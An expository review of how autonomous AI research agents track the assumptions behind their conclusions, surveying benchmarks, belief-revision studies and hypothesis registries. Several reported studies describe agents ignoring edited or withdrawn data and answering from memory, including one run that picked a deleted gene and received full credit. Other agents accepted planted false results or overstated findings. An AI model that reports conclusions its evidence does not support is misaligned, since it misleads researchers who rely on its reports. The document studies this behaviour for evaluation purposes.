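# How autonomous research agents track and revise the assumptions their conclusions depend on

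## Research agents and the assumptions beneath their conclusions

A research agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out steps of research such as proposing hypotheses, writing and running code, interpreting results and drafting papers. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls when the model runs again. An agent's conclusions depend on many assumptions. For example, a reported accuracy depends on a clean test set, a correct program and a fair comparison. If the agent later finds that one of these assumptions is false, it has to work out which conclusions to withdraw, and it can do this only if it kept a record of which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

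*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from question to manuscript. It first builds an archive of research ideas, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches the literature to discard those too close to published work. It then runs the experiments, using either a code template that people supply or code it writes itself. When it writes its own code, it searches through many variants in four stages: a first working implementation, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributed). After each experiment, it writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses those notes and the plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, adds citations, and passes the paper to an automated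 reviewer. One of three manuscripts the team submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

Other accounts describe much the same stages but divide them differently. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), for example, treats literature review and the making of tables and figures as separate stages. Each stage uses the previous stage's output. Since the writing stage draws on notes and plots, a choice that the model made while coding but never noted can affect the headline number without appearing in the paper.

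### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Suppose an agent measures the accuracy of a new method at 0.74 and that of an existing one at 0.71, and writes that the new method is better. The two scores are evidence, and the statement the agent puts forward as a conclusion is a claim. He and Liu (2026) use these numbers in *Beyond Natural Language* to show how evidence differs from a claim. Later discoveries cannot change the fact that 0.74 is greater than 0.71, but an audit of the comparison can still leave the claim unjustified.

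An assumption is anything that must be true for the claim to hold but that the cited evidence does not establish. For instance, the scores do not establish that the test set was clean, and they might look just as convincing if it was not. An assumption is unstated if it appears nowhere in the agent's record. No record could include every assumption, since even a comparison of scores depends on the processor having multiplied correctly. The practical aim is to record those that could plausibly fail and would change the conclusion if they did. In machine learning, assumptions may concern the data, the code and preprocessing, the statistical method, the earlier literature or the scope of the result.

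The most familiar data assumption is that the test examples were not in the model's training data. RVL-CDIP is a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, which models sort into 16 document types. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that 35.2% of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

Code can be wrong without crashing. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the apparent advantage of several new training methods to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Training programs often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up the corrections from all of them before updating the model. In one memory-saving configuration, DeepSpeed passed on only the corrections from the first piece.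 The bug weakened the baseline, ordinary training on worked solutions, but didn't affect the new methods because they ran on other software. Fixing this bug and a lesser one raised the baseline's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. Preprocessing carries similar risks. RVL-CDIP comes as images, so each team chooses its own software to extract the text. Larson and Leach found that this choice alone moved accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive generations of LayoutLM, a well-known family of models for the task, differ by less than one point.

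A comparison that uses a single training run rests on the statistical assumption that another run would have given much the same result. Runs can differ because of the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-improvement method based on majority voting raised accuracy by 0.040 with one seed and lowered it by 0.028 and 0.010 with two others. An agent that had stopped after the first seed would have reported a gain. Error bars also depend on assumptions, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error look smaller than it is.

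An agent that copies a baseline score from an earlier paper also inherits that paper's assumptions. The DeepSpeed bug spread this way. Limozin and colleagues point out that Prefix-RFT, a later method, inherited its weakened baselines from the work on LUFFY. An assumption about code in the first paper had become an assumption about the literature in the second, and rerunning Prefix-RFT would not have exposed it. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) recommends that researchers mark copied numbers, and copy them only when the data splits, input features and tuning match.

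A claim that is wider than the experiment behind it rests on an assumption about scope. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that some striking gains from reinforcement learning (training by reward) appeared mainly in the Qwen2.5 family of models and seldom carried over to others such as Llama. Some studies had reported gains even from random or incorrect rewards. Wu and colleagues point to contamination, since Qwen2.5's training data probably included benchmark questions. On a dataset free of such leakage, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement. The problem of scope was therefore partly a problem of data. Because the groups overlap in this way, they serve better as a list of places to look than as a strict classification.

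### A running example

Suppose an agent has concluded that method M beats a baseline on dataset D (claim C). M scored higher in the main run, E1, and a repeat over several random seeds, E2, suggests that the gap was not luck. The agent treats E1 and E2 as sufficient only together, and an independent replication, E3, as sufficient alone. A support set is a group of evidence items that together suffice for a claim, so C has two support sets, {E1, E2} and {E3}.

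Both sets need assumption P, that the test set of D does not overlap the training set, and both need version Q of the preprocessing code to be correct. The replication is independent of the first two runs, but not of the dataset or the code that prepared it. In short:

C stands if ((E1 and E2) or E3) and P and Q.

This structure comes from *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to explain a ledger for research agents. The paper distinguishes P, a premise of the argument for C, from Q, which C depends on but which is not a reason to believe C. The difference does not matter when deciding whether C still stands.

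If the agent withdraws E1, the first support set fails, but E3 still supports C. If it withdraws E3 as well, C no longer has sufficient support, because the agent never considered E2 enough on its own. If P turns out to be false, C loses both sets, even though every run finished properly and the agent reported every number correctly. An invalidation is an event in which an assumption or a piece of evidence proves false, or someone withdraws or replaces it. A stale claim is one that remains on record after losing something it needed.

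A stale claim may still be true. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) suggests how much a failure of P can affect accuracy. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on four datasets with substantial overlap, but caused no measurable loss on two datasets with little or none. Drops of that size would exceed a three-point lead. But overlap may inflate the baseline's accuracy as much as M's, so the agent cannot tell whether the ranking holds until it repeats the comparison on clean data.

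### How a claim loses its standing

Scientific conclusions of this sort are defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* applies the word to arguments that are rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so new information can overturn the conclusion even when the premises are true. This could happen to C in three ways.

Contrary evidence is the simplest case. A new, careful comparison on D might show the baseline outperforming M. E1, E2 and E3 would still hold, so the agent would have to weigh evidence on both sides. The conflict would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* notes that two empirical studies with sound methods can disagree, whereas if mathematicians offer one proof that a conjecture is true and another that it is false, at least one of the proofs must be faulty.

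C can also lose its support without anyone showing that M is worse. The agent might discover that it read E1 from a corrupted file and that the replication, E3, used a different dataset. It then lacks sufficient grounds for either C or its opposite. The remedy is to produce the missing support again, if possible.

In the remaining case, an exception breaks the inference while the measurement stays correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an object that looks red. One may presume that it is red until one learns that all the light in the room is red. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. The philosopher John Pollock called such a discovery an undercutting defeater, in contrast to a rebutting defeater, which gives a reason to deny the conclusion itself. An undercutting defeater for C might be the discovery that the agent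 tried fifty settings for M and only one for the baseline. Both scores are accurate, so repeating the experiment would return much the same scores and settle nothing. The agent needs a different experiment, in which M and the baseline are tuned equally.

Theories of formal argumentation treat all three as attacks on an argument. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) calls an attack on the conclusion rebutting, an attack on a premise undermining, and an attack on the step between them undercutting. In practice, whether a discovery counts as lost support or as an exception depends partly on what the agent wrote down. If the agent recorded P, it can strike P out when it discovers overlapping test data, and the consequences for C follow mechanically. Otherwise the discovery is an objection from outside the record, and somebody has to notice that it bears on C.

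### Why a log is not a dependency record

A typical agent scaffold stores every prompt, reply and tool call with a timestamp. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that scientists need more than this log, because a record of calls does not by itself identify the claim, link it to a measurement or show that a later draft reused an invalidated result. In their example, an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when the experiment shows a smaller gain or none. The log may well contain both the sentence and a path to the correct figure, but nothing in it connects them.

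A log lacks dependencies, which are recorded links stating that one item needs another. Suppose the log for C lists, in order, preprocessing with Q, then E1, E2, E3 and a draft containing C. Later E2 proves faulty. An agent that knows only the order of events could treat everything after E2 as suspect. It would then discard E3, which does not depend on E2, along with a claim that E3 still supports. Or it could discard E2 alone and never recheck C. P does not appear in the log at all, because the absence of overlap is not an event in the run.

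In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave time order out of the relations in their scheme for agent records, because one step may follow another without depending on it. They add that a log can directly record what triggered a step if the scaffold starts that step in response to an event, but not what shaped the step's inputs or behaviour. Finding that out takes further work, such as replaying the run with an input changed or removed to see whether the outcome differs. Asking the model what it relied on is easier but less reliable, since a model may cite a passage it did not use.

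Records of derivation, which show which files or results were used to make another, provide somewhat more information. But Kumar and colleagues observe that they cannot show whether an input was necessary for a claim, sufficient for it or merely incidental. In the running example, E1, E2 and E3 would all point to C with the same kind of arrow, and the record would not show that E1 and E2 work only as a pair.

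*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a staged pipeline specifies which stage runs next but does not maintain the evidential links between hypotheses, experiments and claims. After a revision, an experiment may no longer test the current hypothesis, but the pipeline will still carry its result forward.

### Four tasks

To revise its conclusions when an assumption fails, an agent must do four things. First, it must record its claims, evidence and assumptions, and the dependencies among them. Recording a dependency is called registration. For C, the agent registers two support sets, P and Q, rather than a flat list of five items. Second, it must find and write down the assumptions it made without noticing. *Solver Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for theoretical physics, notes that this is difficult because the system may not recognise that it made a choice, and nobody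 can scrutinise an assumption until it is written down.

The agent must also detect failures, for example by searching D for duplicates or by noticing that someone has corrected the preprocessing code since version Q. It must then propagate each failure by following the dependencies from the invalidated item to everything that relied on it. Of these tasks, propagation has the longest history in computing, and researchers have studied it since the 1970s as truth maintenance. Propagation can only follow dependencies that have been registered. Kumar and colleagues state this limit for their own ledger, which cannot infer a dependency that nobody entered. If the agent never linked C to P, it can find the overlap in D and follow every recorded link correctly, but still leave C unrevised.

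## What agents do when the evidence under a conclusion changes

An agent that keeps no record of dependencies can still revise a conclusion if its model detects that the evidence has changed and acts on it. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to change the evidence on purpose and know the right response in advance. Zhang and Li reported such an experiment in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026). They edited the data files behind a set of biology questions and ran the same agents on every version.

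Most of the questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark drawn from published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. The agent receives a study's data files, a short background and a multiple-choice question. A single statistic computed from the supplied data could decide only 22 of the 193 questions in the benchmark's discovery portion. Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data did not support the benchmark's answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

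### Three ways to edit the data

For each question, Zhang and Li fixed a reference statistic in advance. This is a calculation that the question implies and whose result picks out one of the options. If the question asks which cell type expresses a gene most strongly, for example, the statistic is the gene's average expression in each cell type. They then edited the data in three ways:

- A null edit leaves the evidence intact. It shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames the cells and donors, so the statistic supports the same option as before.
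- A withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question or one of the groups that the question compares. The statistic then supports no option.
- A flip reverses the evidence, for example by swapping the values of two genes, so that the statistic supports a different option.

Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every edited file and kept a version only if the result was as intended. They also had to hide the edits. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header, and the original files contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the unedited evidence. They therefore used a single program to rewrite every version, including the original, in the same format without these traces.

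A withdrawal resembles the loss of both support sets for claim C in the running example, and a flip resembles a new comparison in which the baseline beats M. But each run started in a fresh workspace, so the agent had no earlier conclusion to defend. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent's answer depends on the data at all, which is a precondition for revising that answer when the data change.

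### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent picks the benchmark's answer, called the key. Evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA, counts a correct answer only if the agent also responds to the withdrawal and follows the flip:

EGA = Pr[ a(original) = k and (a(withdrawn) ≠ a(original) or flag(withdrawn)) and a(flipped) = k′ ]

Here a(·) is the agent's answer on a given version of the data, k is the key, and k′ is the option that the flipped data support. flag(withdrawn) is true if the agent states that the data do not support an answer. Pr is the share of matched sets of runs that meet all the conditions. A stricter variant requires the flag and gives no credit for merely changing the answer.

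One question is which gene identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1. The reference statistic for each gene is its average expression in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 scores highest on the original file. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1, and the flip swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which makes PAX7 the best marker.

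Six agents attempted this question. Three were Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, and two were GPT-5.6 models (Sol and Terra) in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each ran three times on every version. The sixth, a biomedical agent called Biomni that used Sonnet 5, ran once. That makes sixteen sets of runs:

| Agent | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Counts towards EGA |
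|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, no flag | PAX7 | No |
| All others (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, no flag | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy on the original data is 16/16, but EGA is 3/16. The two Terra runs fit a process of elimination, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types and an agent can rule them out without measuring PECAM1. The remaining eleven runs gave the same answer whatever the data contained, as an agent would if it remembered that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells. In one of them, Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full credit from the benchmark.

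### Why a single run is not enough

Reading the run on the original file could not have revealed this, since Opus 5.5 appeared to analyze the data carefully there. Zhang and Li prove that the problem is general. For any run on the original data, there could be two agents that would both produce exactly the same steps and answer, but given the swapped file, one would switch to PAX7 and the other would stay with PECAM1. A grader that sees only the original run must give both agents the same score, although only one agent's answer depends on the data. Establishing that dependence takes at least one more run, because it concerns what the agent would have done with different data.

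A log can still rule out dependence on a file, for instance by showing that the agent never opened it. The proof also does not rule out accurate dependency records, because a record can correctly state which evidence justifies a claim even if the model would have made the claim without that evidence.

### How often the agents followed the evidence

Across the 18 questions, the three Claude models in Claude Code were 95% accurate on the original data, but their EGA was 41%. Random variation does not explain the gap, because answers on the null versions matched the originals 98% of the time, the same rate as two runs on identical data.

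After a withdrawal, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not decide the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. The benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit. After a flip, the agents switched to the option the data now supported in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

The question format explains part of the failure on withdrawn evidence. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for it but not the evidence against the other options, and an agent that must choose one may reasonably choose what is left. When Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the agents never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs, and credit for the keyed answer fell from 77% to 31%. After a flip, the extra option lowered that credit only from 30% to 21%. Flipped data do support an answer, so the lack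 of an option to abstain does not explain why an agent keeps the old one.

More accurate agents were not more responsive. Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly on the original data but had an EGA of 31%, while Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy (87%) and the highest EGA (56%). Some of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after a withdrawal without noting that anything was missing. On the stricter variant of EGA, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. With so few agents, the inverse relation between accuracy and EGA is not statistically significant.

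### Prior knowledge against the data

An agent might fail to follow a flip because it cannot analyse the data well, or because it already believes it knows the answer. The Claude models had considerable prior knowledge and answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the text and files of ten questions with a meaningless identifier. The data still supported the same options, but the models could no longer recall what the genes do.

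Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with the original data fell only from 94% to 91%. On the flipped data, the share of runs that followed the evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but they often set its result aside when they could see the familiar names.

Hiding the names also removes other cues, so Zhang and Li treat the result as support for this explanation rather than proof that it is the only one. One of their comparisons is slight evidence against the explanation. Agents followed flips in 62% of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data, against 57% on the rest. The renaming experiment deserves more weight because it compares the same questions with and without names, while those two groups of questions differ in many ways.

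Keeping the original answer is not always a mistake. A biologist who found rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of rod cells, to be far more active in cone cells would probably suspect an error in the file before doubting the textbook. In one run, Sonnet 5 found the rhodopsin gene highest in cones, concluded that the column looked mislabelled, and answered "rods" from known biology. It had in effect proposed an undercutting defeater, and the file was in fact wrong, because Zhang and Li had moved the values.

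Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the key never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). Zhang and Li also object that agents applied such suspicion selectively, to evidence that contradicted the expected answer. This reply is good for runs where the agent was silent, but weaker for the rhodopsin run, where the agent named the measurement it rejected and explained why, so another researcher could check whether the column was mislabelled.

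The agents' reports about their evidence were often more informative than their answers. After a flip, runs that followed the evidence described the data as fully supporting their answer 84% of the time, compared with 13% for runs that kept the old answer. A scaffold could treat a report of less than full support as a warning. When a judge model graded the runs against the original key, a run that followed the flip had only a 0.11 chance of outscoring one that did not. That chance rose to 0.82 when the judge's instructions added that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. Selecting or training agents on the original-key score may therefore reward them for ignoring changed evidence.

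Zhang and Li built and checked each edit by hand, and the experiment has only 18 questions, so its estimates are imprecise. Opus 5.5 followed 59% of flips, with a 95% interval from 39% to 80%. The questions also came from published studies whose findings a model may have seen in training, so the results probably overstate how much memory would influence a model's conclusions about new research.

Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, where the models had little to recall. The Claude models' answers changed in step with the flipped data 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%). Their main weakness was imprecise analysis. But on two of the problems, where withdrawing the evidence meant scrambling the link between genes and traits, they never reported that anything was missing. They fitted a statistical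 model to the scrambled data and reported no effect, so in real research a fault like this would be recorded as a negative finding.

### Belief revision within a run

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied what agents do with evidence as they collect it, using more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure correctly. In others it has to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents, or to work out a hidden resistor network from measurements between its terminals. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models, including those Zhang and Li tested, have since overtaken all three.

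The team turned a sample of transcripts into graphs to study the agents' reasoning. Each node is a step of one of six types: stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, making a judgment, updating a belief or committing to a hypothesis. Each edge records a relation between two steps, such as one using or contradicting another. The team then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. If an agent states a hypothesis, tests it, obtains a contrary result and changes its belief, the graph contains a loop from hypothesis to test to update. If it obtains a result and never refers to it again, no edge connects the evidence node to a later step.

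In 68% of the transcripts, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and it revised one in response to a refutation in only 26%. It proposed a hypothesis without designing a test for it in 53% of the transcripts, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

These figures are shares of all transcripts, including those in which no revision was due. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may never meet a refutation, and its transcript would still count among the 71%, so the 26% does not mean that agents ignored three refutations in four. Unused evidence was also most common in the procedural domains (82%), where it may matter least because many outputs merely confirm that a step has finished. The rate was 60% in domains that call for testing hypotheses, which is still high for tasks meant to learn from each measurement.

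Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, did the labelling. It identified the steps and relations and had to attach a supporting quotation to each. On 25 transcripts, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (92.6%). An expert had revised the labelling instructions until the output matched their own reading, which may account for some of that agreement. The sample included only agents that wrote out their reasoning between actions. The graphs could capture only what the agents wrote, so an agent that took a result into account without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it.

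### Whether the scaffold makes a difference

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much an agent's success depends on its model and how much on its scaffold. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from separate test questions, then used these estimates and the features of each run to predict success. Of the variance their statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone will not fix the faults they found, and that developers will probably have to train models to reason differently.

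That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The study compared two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface. Both then add the result to the conversation and let the model continue. Neither makes the model record what a claim depends on or reopens a claim when its evidence fails. The 1.5% is also a share of the variance in task success, not in how often agents revised their beliefs. Changing the format of tool calls therefore makes little difference to task success, but the study did not test how much a dependency record would help.

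In a further experiment, the team gave agents part of a transcript from an earlier run, replaying its actions so that the agent resumed from the same point. In procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning model, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate above the baseline. In identifying ions, interpreting spectra and planning chemical syntheses, success improved only when the agent received all but the last step or two of a successful run. This counts against the idea that showing a model examples of sound reasoning will be enough, although the transcript was still a log, and the agent had to work out for itself which parts mattered.

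### Planted false results

Evidence can also be wrong when an agent first receives it. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises that test whether agents notice. An agent sees a paper's topic, proposes a subtopic and designs a study, and the software returns a written result. The agent can then repeat the study, explore another subtopic or draw its conclusions. The software replaces some true results with plausible ones that contradict the paper, at a rate the experimenter sets. Cui counts a false result as caught if the agent asks to repeat the study immediately afterwards.

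The models, among them o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally asked for more repeats as false results became more common, but they still missed many of them. As a control, Cui showed them the false results outside the exercise and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time, and the share they caught could be even lower within the exercise. Cui attributes this decline to the length of the task. On this explanation, an agent that is also planning its next step and keeping its reasoning consistent has less attention available to question the latest result.

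The lower rate inside the exercise might reflect a reluctance to spend steps on checking rather than a loss of judgment. The agents questioned a third of the false results and almost none of the genuine ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they needed strong grounds before they would check. They also had only a description of each result, with no data file or code to inspect, so they could check a result only by asking for the study to be repeated. Under either explanation, the false results they accepted became premises for later steps.

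Cui's scoring accounts for whether the agent had evidence for its conclusions. A judge model gives each expected conclusion 1 if the agent fully recovered it, 0.6 if it partly did and 0 otherwise. The software multiplies this score by the share of the required results that the agent saw in their genuine form. If a conclusion needs four results and the agent saw two genuine ones and two false ones, a perfect statement of the conclusion gets half credit. This limits the credit for reciting a published finding from memory. It does not show that the agent used the results it saw, for the reason that Zhang and Li prove. Memory probably helped, since every model except DeepSeek-R1 performed worse on papers published after its training data ended.

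### Corrections in public

Agents sometimes withdraw their own claims even when nobody has planted an error or asked them to look for one. From August 19 to November 12, 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories carried out research on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. According to Times Higher Education, people chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents published 936 studies, with each agent typically leading one, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. The organisers found that agents "routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public". One agent posted a message headed "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and explained that it was not waiting until the end of the study because the error should not go unshared. In some communities the agents formed, they commonly retracted mistaken claims before publication.

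This is better behaviour than the transcripts of Ríos-García and colleagues suggest, perhaps because these agents worked on longer projects, alongside other agents that criticised their plans and reran their calculations. But corrected errors are easier to see in the record than uncorrected ones, and without knowing how many errors the agents made, nobody can say what share they corrected. Zhang and Li and Cui, by contrast, knew exactly what they had changed. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, adds that the organisers had not fully verified how far people intervened, so people may have helped with some of the corrections.

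Many errors survived until someone ran the code. Times Higher Education reports that when evaluation relied on the manuscript alone, agents often overstated negative findings and overlooked mistakes in their programs. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as editors and reviewers, who ran the code and data and caught flaws that reading the text had missed. Kiến Thức reports that using code and data to test important criticisms from reviewers overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already drawn serious criticism, so the proportion is weak evidence about the other studies.

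The finished papers nevertheless looked sound. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a blind comparison in which two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers alongside recent human preprints. The agents' papers averaged 9.32 out of 10 for how well their conclusions matched the evidence presented, while the human preprints averaged 7.23. A paper can score well on this measure even if a bug produced its evidence.

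## Recording hypotheses, evidence and assumptions during a run

A usable record of claim C in the running example needs the two support sets, the assumptions P and Q, and an identifier and exact wording for C. It also needs to point to the files and code versions behind each run and keep earlier versions of each entry, so that a reader can see when and why the agent revised it.

The best time to write these entries is during the work. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Last Human-Written Paper* that software should capture the links between claims, code, evidence and decisions while the conversation that produced them is still available. Anyone who reconstructs the links later from transcripts loses some of the reasoning behind them.

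### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) give a research agent a registry of hypotheses and seven tools for reading and changing it. The agent runs experiments as usual but has to manage its hypotheses through the tools. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, or HEP, has five main steps:

1. The agent proposes a hypothesis. The registry assigns a permanent identifier and stores the wording, an observation that would test it, and a prior, which is the agent's initial estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. The agent must explain the estimate in writing.
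2. The agent runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis. It labels the result as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability with its reasons.
3. The registry checks whether the new probability may take effect. For computations and analyses, the agent must certify that the setup was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the registry stores the result, marks it insufficient and leaves the belief where it was.
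4. The agent requests a verdict. The registry accepts "supported" only if the belief is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2. The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further as "dormant", but must give a reason.
5. The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge several into a new one, provided that each parent has a verdict or at least one piece of evidence. The registry records the parents.

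Every step adds an event to the hypothesis's log, along with the event's author. The log is append-only, meaning the software never overwrites or deletes entries. The software works out the current belief and status by replaying the log from the start. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, ties each event to the one before it, so later alterations would be detectable.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested HEP with GPT-5.5 on three questions about crystals. For each, the agent had to work out which structure a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable for the compounds in a family, and why. One family was the double perovskites, oxides in which two metals share one type of site and may alternate, form layers or columns, or mix at random. The agent proposed that the arrangement depends on Jahn–Teller and spin-state compatibility (roughly, whether the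 electrons of the two metals distort the surrounding crystal in compatible ways). The idea was plausible from textbooks, and the agent gave it a prior of 0.50. Its tests lowered this to 0.14, and it marked the hypothesis as refuted. A refinement based on complementary redox and bonding behaviour fell from 0.58 to 0.18 and was also refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi, who read this history directly from the log, say the two failures led the agent to look for exceptions caused by the metal on the other type of site, and those exceptions remain in its final rule.

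The agent states the probabilities itself rather than computing them with a formula. By Bayes' rule, a fall from 0.50 to 0.14 is correct if the test results were about six times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true (0.86/0.14 ≈ 6.1). HEP does not require the agent to report this ratio. The registry can therefore block a verdict at 0.3, but it cannot detect when a result was too weak to justify lowering the belief to 0.14. The agent also certifies its own evidence, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that automatic checks or an independent auditor could do this instead.

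HEP has no field for assumptions. An agent that used it for claim C could mention P when certifying each of the three runs, but someone would then have to search the certifications to find every result that relied on P. The agent could instead register P as a separate hypothesis, but the registry links hypotheses only by descent. Since C is not a refinement of P, refuting P would leave C marked as supported. The protocol also has no step that reopens a merged hypothesis when the evidence for one of its parents fails.

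### The comparison with a planning agent

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the HEP agent with one that makes a plan, executes it and then replans. Both agents had the same model, goal and computational tools, and each completed three runs. The researchers classified every step as proposing a hypothesis, testing, recording evidence, updating a belief, reaching a verdict or revising a hypothesis. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's steps, and belief updates made up 0%. In the HEP runs, a belief update immediately followed 78% of the steps that recorded evidence.

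Part of this contrast comes from how the analysis counted belief updates. It automatically counted one whenever an attachment changed the number in the registry. The planning agent had no such number, so an update counted only if GPT-5.5 found one when classifying the agent's free text. A planning agent that dropped an idea after a bad result without saying so would have scored zero. Takahara and Mizoguchi mention that prompts about beliefs might draw out explicit updates. The comparison does show that HEP led this model to write down its beliefs, while planning alone did not.

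The registry also revealed a possible weakness in the agent's testing. Across the three tasks, evidence overturned the agent's initial expectations in both directions, but every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended as supported. Either the agent gave high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test its favourites severely enough. The origin of the hypotheses partly supports the first explanation. The average prior was 0.35 for hypotheses proposed from scratch, 0.70 for refinements and 0.81 for mergers, so many of the high priors belonged to hypotheses built on earlier evidence. But the average merger started above the 0.8 threshold for support, so the threshold alone would not have required any new evidence. A reviewer with limited time might start with these hypotheses and check whether any of their tests could have produced evidence against them.

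### Whether a record makes conclusions more accurate

Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in success, which suggests that a registry should make little difference, although neither of their scaffolds had one. Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that the model largely determines the quality of reasoning. They claim that HEP makes the reasoning visible, but even that depends on the model. On one task, GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left 36% open. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out computations but never attached a result to any hypothesis, so it produced an ordinary log despite having a registry.

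Takahara and Mizoguchi do not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions. Each of their main HEP runs ended with a rule that correctly predicted the preferred structures of compounds the agent had not examined when it formed the rule. This is good evidence for the rules, but the planning agent might have found equally good ones. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), which describes a protocol for judging evidence against a list of candidate explanations, has the same gap. Its audit measured whether the model followed the protocol, not whether the individual judgments were correct.

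*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) begins with the failures of a ReAct agent on two benchmarks in which an agent runs simulated experiments to discover a hidden law. In roughly a quarter of the failures the paper categorises, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise its belief.

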